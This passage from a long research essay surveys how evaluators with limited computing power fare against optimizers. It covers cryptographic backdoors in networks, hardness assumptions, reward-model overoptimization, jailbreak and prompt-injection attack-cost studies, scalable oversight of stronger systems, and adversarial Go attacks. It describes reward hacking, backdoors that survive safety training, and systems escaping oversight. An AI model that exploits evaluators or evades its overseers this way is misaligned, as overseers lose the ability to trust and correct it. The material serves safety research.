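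The defender's main difficulty is getting the labelled examples. The theorem assumes that these examples come from the same distribution as the attacker's and include triggers with correct labels. Having the weights doesn't provide them, and an attacker can make triggers extremely rare in ordinary use. The defender might get some from deliberate testing or from investigating an incident.

Kaneko also tried an existing method that searches a model for likely triggers. For one or two phrases, the defender needed no more examples than with correct labels. For three to eight, it needed about three times as many, and for ten, most runs failed even with 10,000.

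An attacker who wants a key that no efficient defender can reconstruct must therefore use another route, such as the random numbers used in training, direct changes to the weights, or training inputs chosen using the key. An optimizer that had no part in building the evaluator can't use any of these routes, and can get a comparable secret only by writing the questions.

### Hardness that protects the evaluator

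An evaluator can also use a computationally hard problem against its attacker. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, start with any classifier that small alterations can fool, then change the task so that each example carries a digital signature. The new classifier checks the signature, rejects the input if it is invalid, and otherwise gives the old classifier's answer. An efficient attacker who alters the example can't forge a new signature for it, but one with unlimited time can find a valid one by trying every possible string.

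The classifier needs the verification key to check signatures. Using a fixed key would require giving the learner more than examples, so Garg and colleagues use a new pair of keys for each example and include the verification key in the input. An attacker might then replace that key with its own and sign the altered input. To prevent this, they encode the verification key with an error-correcting code, so that replacing it would take more changes than the attacker is allowed. The classifier can then withstand an efficient attacker that changes a constant fraction of the bits, even though an attacker with unlimited computing power could defeat it by changing only a few.

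A second construction works for classifiers that must always answer. The task is to decide whether an input contains a valid signature. Examples of the first class contain n copies of a valid signature, and examples of the second contain n copies of an invalid string. The classifier answers "first class" if it finds at least one valid copy. To hide a valid signature, an attacker must damage all n copies, which is more of the input than it is allowed to change. To add a valid signature, it must forge one. An attacker with unlimited computing power can forge a signature and write it over one copy of the invalid string, which fools the classifier on every example of the second class, or half of all examples.

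Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose a classifier is noticeably more robust against efficient attackers than against unlimited ones. We can write a logic formula that has a solution exactly when some permitted alteration fools the classifier on a given example. With some amplification, this gives an efficient way to generate formulas that almost always have a solution but that no efficient algorithm can solve. This method doesn't also produce the solutions, and they leave open whether such a classifier would also yield a one-way function.

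Photographs don't usually have signatures, and nobody knows whether image classifiers can get this kind of protection without them. A laboratory could require its instruments to sign their measurements, which would stop a supplier from altering the results. But a signature only shows where a measurement came from, so it can't establish whether the molecule is any good. The version with a new key for each example offers even less protection against an optimizer that writes the whole input, because the optimizer can generate its own keys and sign anything.

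### When the optimizer only has more time

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, a filter with much less computing power than a model cannot always screen that model's inputs.

An evaluator can therefore need substantial computing power of its own. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much is enough in a game where a defender trains a classifier and shows it to an attacker, who sends back a batch of inputs. The defender must either classify most of them correctly or raise an alarm, but must not raise alarms about ordinary inputs. If the attacker can run T steps, about T² steps are enough for the defender whenever a defence exists under the paper's assumptions. For an attacker with a trillion steps, that is about 10^24 steps, so the result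 is of little practical help to an evaluator with less computing power than the attacker.

Głuch and colleagues construct a task for which an attacker can produce inputs that look ordinary but fool every defender within a given computing budget, even though the attacker uses less computing power than the defenders. Their construction uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets people compute with encrypted data without decrypting it. They also prove that any attack of this kind would provide a building block for cryptography. For tasks of bounded VC dimension, a defence works even against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

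The order in which the two sides act also affects how much work each must do. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) studies classifiers built from ReLU units. Finding a single alteration to an input that fools such a classifier is NP-hard. Training a classifier to resist every alteration belongs to a class of problems that complexity theorists believe is harder, because even checking a proposed set of weights means ruling out every alteration.

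The attacker's problem becomes the harder one if the defender waits for the input and then checks whether a small change would flip the classifier's answer. That check is NP-hard, but the attacker must find an input that both fools the classifier and passes the check. Like Cooper's theorem on Bayesian networks, these results concern the worst case, so they don't imply that either side's task is hard for a typical network. They still give an evaluator with limited computing power a reason to save some of it for the particular input it receives.

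## Do the hardness assumptions still stand?

Most theorems about what an evaluator with limited computing power can't do assume that some mathematical problem has no efficient algorithm. In 2026, AI systems disproved one famous assumption of this kind and found new algorithms for several related problems. The table shows what the main negative results assume.

| Subject | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
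| Inference | No efficient algorithm computes, or even roughly estimates, every posterior in a Bayesian network | P ≠ NP |
| Inference | No efficient algorithm samples from every posterior or prices the bettor's tickets | One-way functions exist |
| Robust classifiers | Finding the hidden subspace takes exponentially many queries | None, but the theorem covers only statistical-query learners |
| Robust classifiers | No efficient learner becomes robust when the input hides the label cryptographically | One-way functions exist |
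| Backdoors | Queries can't reveal a signature backdoor | Secure signatures exist, which follows from one-way functions |
| Backdoors | Reading the weights can't reveal the Fourier backdoor | Worst-case problems on unstructured lattices are hard, even for quantum computers |
| Backdoors | Only the key holder can find extremely close collisions in a compressing network | Problems on unstructured lattices are hard |
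| Backdoors | Reading the weights can't reveal the ReLU backdoor | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Backdoors | Reading the weights can't reveal a backdoor in an obfuscated network | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist |

If P equalled NP, only the hidden-subspace theorem would still hold. P versus NP was still open in November 2026, as Lance Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). The assumption that was disproved in October is not in the table, but many estimates of how hard these problems are had relied on it.

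### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of the variables satisfies a formula with three terms per clause. Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables. The August 2026 record listed in *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* is consistent with ETH, since the number of steps still doubles with every 2.6 extra variables. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow expressed some doubt about several such assumptions, including a stronger version of ETH, but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon.

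OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026. An internal Anthropic model had found a similar algorithm ten days earlier with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, leaving aside a polynomial factor, as

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

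The ratio of log log n to √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c can work. But the ratio shrinks extremely slowly. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the new algorithm would overtake the August record only at about 2^560 variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The real constants are much worse. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's best version tries every setting unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which is too many for any computer to store.

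Both companies' algorithms also count the satisfying settings, as exact inference requires in the networks that Cooper built from formulas. Given T = true, the posterior probability that x is true is the fraction of satisfying settings in which x is true. So an evaluator can now compute these posteriors in less than exponential time. But that time still grows faster than any polynomial, so the algorithms don't contradict Cooper's theorem, which assumes only that P differs from NP.

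The new algorithm doesn't break one-way functions either. Inverting f by solving a formula requires roughly one variable for each step in computing f. A function with a 256-bit input might take 100,000 steps, so its formula would have about 100,000 variables. Even with a hidden constant of 1, the algorithm would need more than 2^99,000 steps to solve it, while there are only 2^256 inputs to try. Fortnow points out that the same growth in the number of variables prevents the algorithm from speeding up other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem.

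If computing f takes only a fixed multiple of n steps, its formula stays small, so the new algorithm can invert f in less than fully exponential time. But f can still be one-way, because the definition only requires inversion to take more than polynomial time.

The hardness of sparse PCA also doesn't depend on a problem taking exponential time. It rests on the conjecture that no polynomial-time method solves the planted clique problem. A known algorithm solves that problem in roughly n^(2 log₂ n) steps by checking every group of slightly more than 2 log₂ n people, because chance almost never produces a group that large in which everyone knows everyone else.

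The refutation of ETH does weaken claims about exact rates of growth. To prove their lower bound for tests that can query the evaluator, Dwork and colleagues assumed that counting k-cliques among d points takes about d^(ck) steps. ETH implies a bound of this form even for finding a single k-clique, so its refutation removes an important argument for the assumption. The assumption could still be true, because a false hypothesis can have true consequences.

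### Factoring and elliptic curves

Less than 24 hours after the refutations appeared, Rousseau (2026) reused the counting method in *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^o(1)* to factor numbers without random choices. The best previous guarantee for such a method was about N^(1/5) steps for a number N, and the new exponent approaches zero as N grows. Methods that use random choices were already faster than this, so the result doesn't make the 617-digit number on the ticket any easier to factor.

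According to kjfriedo's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, researchers in Bochum posted a subexponential algorithm for elliptic curves at the end of October. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on the difficulty of working out how many times someone has added a point on a curve to itself. For a 256-bit curve, the standard attack takes about 2^128 steps.

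The weaknesses that led to official warnings in early December may be more practical. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) reports that the "recent discoveries" announced by the US National Security Agency (NSA) concern elliptic curves and leave RSA intact. *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) describes rumours about 256-bit elliptic curves. If these accounts are right, the factoring ticket is safer than Matthew Prince's advice suggested.

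An efficient attack on elliptic curves would not undermine the theorem about signature backdoors, because a supplier can build signatures from any one-way function. But the 2021 obfuscation construction by Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai uses pairings, operations that cryptographers build from elliptic curves. An efficient attack on those curves would break the construction, and the backdoor theorem that relies on obfuscation would then need another way to obfuscate programs. An algorithm only slightly faster than exponential would not contradict the construction's assumptions.

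### The lattice papers

An unstructured lattice (a grid of points) in n dimensions generally takes a table of about n² numbers to describe. In a typical structured lattice, one row of n numbers determines a whole block of the table. Each later row in the block shifts the previous one along by one place and changes the sign of the number that wraps around. This saves space and time, but an attacker might exploit the pattern.

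On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices. One gives a quantum algorithm for structured lattices. The other three support the security of lattice cryptography, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). If each row has a fixed number k of structured blocks, each of size n, the quantum algorithm takes n^(O(log n)) steps. This grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2^n. For example, when n = 256, n^(log₂ n) is only 2^64.

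The actual number of operations is much higher because the exponent also contains a polynomial in k and hidden constants. CIRG, the panel of cryptographers who reviewed the papers, estimated that breaking even the smallest version of the US standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more than earlier attacks need. The standards also reach higher security levels by increasing k while keeping n at 256, but the speed-up appears only when n grows. According to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), the best practical attacks ignore the structure entirely.

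The backdoor theorems use unstructured lattices. The proof for the Fourier backdoor starts from short-vector problems on arbitrary lattices, and the compressing network's first layer is a matrix of independent random numbers, so Anthropic's attack doesn't apply to either. A supplier who replaced that matrix with a structured one to save memory would lose the theorem's protection and might give the bank a pattern to look for.

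Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. These failures matter because the evidence for the hardness assumptions is largely that attacks have failed. Oded Regev's *On Lattices, Learning with Errors* (2024), first published in 2005, introduced the learning with errors problem (LWE), a close relative of the problem behind the Fourier backdoor. The paper linked the difficulty of LWE to a conjecture about quantum computers, and its only evidence for the conjecture was that no known quantum algorithm beat ordinary ones. CIRG regards Anthropic's unsuccessful search as meaningful further evidence.

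Attacks on unstructured lattices have improved somewhat, however. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm that solves unstructured LWE in about 2^(n/ln ln n) steps, up to a constant in the exponent, for certain combinations of error size and number range. Since ln ln n stays below 4 until n exceeds 10²³, this is only slightly faster than exponential. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a derivation that Nigel Smart prompted ChatGPT to write, applies the counting method from the ETH refutation to lattice problems, mainly structured ones. It also gives only a slight improvement, and the counting method needs such enormous inputs that the derivation can't be used to work out the size at which the attack would become faster than existing ones.

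In August, Daniel Simon, a cryptographer at Amazon's cloud division AWS, posted what he claimed was a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which involves finding a hidden shift between two patterns encoded in quantum states. Regev had shown in 2002 that solving this problem in a certain way would also solve short-vector problems on unstructured lattices, so a correct algorithm would have threatened the assumption behind the Fourier backdoor itself. fprox (2026) recounts in *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* that another cryptographer questioned one of the lemmas within a week, and that by 15 August a refutation had shown that the algorithm doesn't run in polynomial time.

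### When the optimizer finds the algorithm

A hardness assumption, if true, covers every algorithm, including undiscovered ones. But an evaluator that relies on a particular key size needs an estimate of how much computation an attack would take, and the theorems rarely supply one. Aggarwal and Jin (2026), in *Time vs Success Probability Tradeoff for SVP and BDD*, note that even if the underlying lattice problems take exponential time, the standard proofs guarantee only a subexponential lower bound on the computation needed to solve LWE. They obtain sharper estimates by conjecturing that no algorithm does much better than the ones they analyse.

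This kind of safety margin can shrink without warning. Suppose the evaluator can run 2^50 steps and the optimizer 2^70, and the best known way to factor a ticket's number takes 2^100. Neither can tell which tickets printed by someone else are worthless. If the optimizer then finds a method that takes 2^60 steps, it can pick out the worthless tickets, but the evaluator can't check them even if it knows the method.

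The optimizer also doesn't have to publish what it finds. Anthropic's model found its 3-SAT algorithm eleven days before the company posted the paper, and the company showed its lattice results to cryptographers two weeks before releasing them. A less scrupulous discoverer could wait much longer. Wang suspects that the NSA had known about the elliptic-curve weakness since 2015. The evidence is circumstantial, mainly that the agency left 256-bit curves off a list of approved methods it drew up that year and still accepts the listed methods as a stopgap.

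The evaluator can use new algorithms too. If a faster method cuts factoring from 2^60 steps to 2^45, the evaluator can factor the tickets itself, and the optimizer loses its advantage. The optimizer's extra computing power helps on a given ticket only when factoring it takes more steps than the evaluator can run but no more than the optimizer can, so a faster method can either create the advantage or remove it.

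When the bettor writes the questions and keeps the answers, better algorithms can only help the evaluator, because the bettor already knows r and gains nothing from a faster way to compute it.

Better algorithms threaten an evaluator that uses cryptography to protect itself. A laboratory that requires signed measurements would have to replace its signature scheme before an optimizer learned to forge signatures. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow describes a future in which AI provides most of the practical benefits of P = NP without destroying cryptography. The laboratory could then keep using its signature scheme, but a bettor could also still use cryptography to hide information.

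A protection can also fail while its hardness assumption stands. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to search for flaws in published cryptographic constructions, and eight of these did not deliver what their designers had promised. In every case the designers had used the assumption incorrectly. One signature scheme condensed each message into a short string before signing, using a hash function that gave two different readable messages the same string. A signature on one would therefore also be valid for the other, so a supplier could have a harmless report signed and then substitute a different one.

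An evaluator can run the same kind of search on its own protections before it relies on them. It can also follow CIRG's advice to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. If the laboratory requires two signatures on each measurement, one based on lattices and one on hash functions, an optimizer that finds a fast algorithm for lattice problems still can't forge the hash-based signature.

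## What experiments show as each side gets more computing power

Experimenters test everyday evaluators, such as spam filters, by giving the evaluator, the optimizer or both more computing power and measuring how often the evaluator makes mistakes. Hardness assumptions are of little use for studying these evaluators, because their tasks may not be hard in the cryptographic sense.

### Searching for answers that a reward model likes

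A *reward model* is a network that scores a language model's answers, usually after training on people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers then search for answers with high scores. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this search affects the answers' true quality. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human judges and treated its scores as the true quality. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the results. An optimizer then drew n answers to each question and kept the one that a small model scored highest.

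As n grew, the small model's score kept rising, but the true value rose, levelled off and then fell. It followed the curve

R = d(α − βd), with d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d measures how far the search has moved from the language model's typical answers, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true value peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If the peak comes at n = 1,000 answers, the true value falls back to that of a randomly picked answer at about 50 billion answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which trains the language model itself to earn high scores, produced a similar rise and fall in true value.

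The small models' errors can't have been normally distributed, because the true value would then have kept rising instead of falling, as it did for the molecules without the quirk. The models may have made rare but large errors.

Larger reward models reached higher peaks in true value, and the coefficients changed smoothly with reward model size. The optimizer's size mattered less. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the search than one with 1.2 billion, but the true value of its answers peaked after almost the same amount of search, and the gap between score and true value was nearly the same.

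More training data also raised the true value. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on new comparisons resist search equally well, whether they reached that error through size or through data. The experiment therefore can't show whether the small reward models lacked computing power or information. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall occurs when developers train a language model directly on people's choices, without a reward model.

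### Ensembles and approximate posteriors

If better Bayesian inference is the remedy, several reward models should be harder to exploit than one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained five on the same data with different random seeds, and scored each answer by either the lowest of the five scores or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. With either rule, the true value of the chosen answer did not fall, even when the optimizer chose from 12,500 answers. The final true value was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With a plain average of the five scores, the true value still fell when labels were wrong.

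With reinforcement learning, the fall was harder to prevent. The cautious rules reduced it, but stopping it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the quality of the answers.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, approximated the posterior more directly. Their method finds the best-fitting weights and fits a normal distribution to the posterior around them, so every score comes with an estimate of its uncertainty. Subtracting a multiple of that uncertainty from the score reduced the fall in true value. In one example without this penalty, an answer that endlessly repeated words like "quality" and "integrity" scored 7.1 with the small reward model and −0.9 with the large one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026)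 also subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each score.

An exact Bayesian evaluator would not need such a penalty. The penalty presumably helps here because the approximate posterior overrates the answers that a search selects. Averaging can even worsen the overrating. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) examines a standard Bayesian treatment that averages e^(r/β) over the possible rewards r, where β is a constant. With β = 1, an answer whose reward is equally likely to be 0 or 2 counts as if its reward were 1.43, above its mean of 1, so uncertainty raises its score.

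Results with real human preferences were less encouraging than those of Coste and colleagues. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used reward models to pick the best of several summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare the winner with an ordinary summary. The larger model scored the winner higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model picked it, 87.3% with five that shared their initial training, and 90% with five trained separately from the start.

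Unlike the hundred sets of formulas in the drug example, the reward models made the same mistakes, even when trained separately. Reinforcement learning for helpfulness raised the share of answers written as lists from about 8% in the training data to about half, because all five models favoured lists. Summaries doubled in length because the models also shared a preference for longer ones. Disagreement within an ensemble may also be a poor guide to error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that Gleave and Irving found only a weak relation between disagreement and error in 2022, which they attributed partly to the members' common base model.

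### When attackers and defenders both spend more

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) varied computing power on both sides in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They used language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly for classification tasks such as detecting spam or judging whether a film review is positive.

Larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, though, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a third task, saying which of two words is longer. The models had learned a fragile method for that task, which a few lines of ordinary code can solve perfectly, so a successful attack doesn't imply that the right answer is hard to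 compute.

Adversarial training helped much more. On several tasks, five rounds of it cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation. Howe and colleagues then measured how much an attacker must increase its computation to keep succeeding 2% of the time on the spam task. At every model size, when the defender doubled the computation it used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than double its own. But for the same amount of defensive computation, larger models took more computation to attack. If that trend continues, attacking large enough models will eventually take more computation than defending them.

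Canale (2026) reanalysed these data in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* and found that the computation needed to push attack success below 10% grows as the model's size to the power 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much computation for defensive training, but ten times as much for initial training on the same data. This is good news for defenders, but it doesn't show what happens when attackers also use more computation.

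Canale also planted a backdoor in newer models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. When the trainer knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the backdoor. When the trainer didn't know it, safety training failed to remove the backdoor at four of the five sizes. Canale makes no claim about the leading commercial models.

How much a model's size helps it resist an attack also depends on the attack. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how much computation an attacker needs to get a chatbot to comply with half of a set of harmful requests. The table compares an attack that uses a lot of computation with one that uses little, on three sizes of the same model. Computation is given in trillions of arithmetic operations per request.

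| Parameters | Expensive attack: cost of 50% success | Expensive attack: success after ten steps | Cheap attack: cost of 50% success | Cheap attack: success after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

The attack that used more computing power needed 20 times as much against a target about 15 times as large, but much of that increase came from running the larger target. The other attack needed only 2.8 times as much, and an attacker can choose which to use. Safety training didn't always help either. Within the ten steps allowed, the first attack never reached 50% success against one model with 4 billion parameters, but it did against a version with extra safety training.

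Measurements like these give only a lower limit on what attackers can do, because an attack that nobody tried might succeed every time. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Nasr and others attacked 12 defences whose reported attack success rates were near zero. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time.

### More reasoning about each input

An evaluator can also use its extra computing power on the input it is judging, as the designers of Scientist AI propose. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI paper, tested this with the company's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The models received arithmetic problems along with text they were told to ignore, in which an attacker tried to make them answer wrongly. The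 attacker succeeded more often when it made more effort, but for any fixed effort, its success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The models had no special training against these attacks.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels, about 16 at each of the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. Attacks that had worked at another level succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

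Longer reasoning did not help when the rules were vague. An attacking program that could reword requests for harmful information succeeded within a few attempts at every level. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to rewordings that the model's rules arguably allowed, which left no clear right answer for longer reasoning to find. At all but the lowest level, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases, apparently because it had got stuck in unproductive loops. Other attacks worked by getting the model to reason less.

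Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller, openly available models. But when attackers had access to the reasoning, more of it consistently made the models less robust. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra reasoning helps most when a model is already robust and the attacked inputs resemble its training data. Extra reasoning would therefore help an evaluator least against an optimizer that searches far from the evaluator's training data.

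### Overseeing a more capable system

The evaluator in these experiments faced a deliberate attacker, but an evaluator may also have to supervise a system that is simply more capable. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) rates both sides on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9%. The study uses four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a contest over backdoors in computer code, and one called Wargames. A player's rating in each game rises with its general ability, except when it is too weak to do the task at all or so strong that more ability no longer helps.

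The study then considers a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated chance that oversight succeeds is 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoored code and 9.4% for Wargames. These chances fall further when the overseen systems are stronger.

A gap in ability can come from better data or training methods as well as from more computing power, so the figures don't isolate the effect of computing power. Larger systems also don't always escape oversight more often than smaller ones. Canale cites a study that used a lie detector to supervise the training of Llama 3 models. Undetected deception fell from 34% for the 1-billion-parameter model to 14% for the 405-billion-parameter model, although the trend was reliable only for detectors that catch at least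 80% of lies.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, the less capable player can win. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, a leading Go program. These attackers won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although training them took less computing power than training KataGo. They won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same attack worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

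So the side with more computing power does not always win. The attacker had the easier task, since it needed to find only one weakness in a fixed opponent, while KataGo had to judge every position it might meet. KataGo had all the information it needed, because the rules of Go determine the value of every position. People can understand how the attack works, which suggests that the right judgement in those positions is not especially hard to compute, but KataGo had not learned it in training.

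The weakness remained after developers trained KataGo against the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a more drastic attempt to fix it, replacing KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, a different design for processing images. The new program reached superhuman strength but was slower to train and played worse with the same computing power per move. None of the defences in that study withstood new attackers trained against them.
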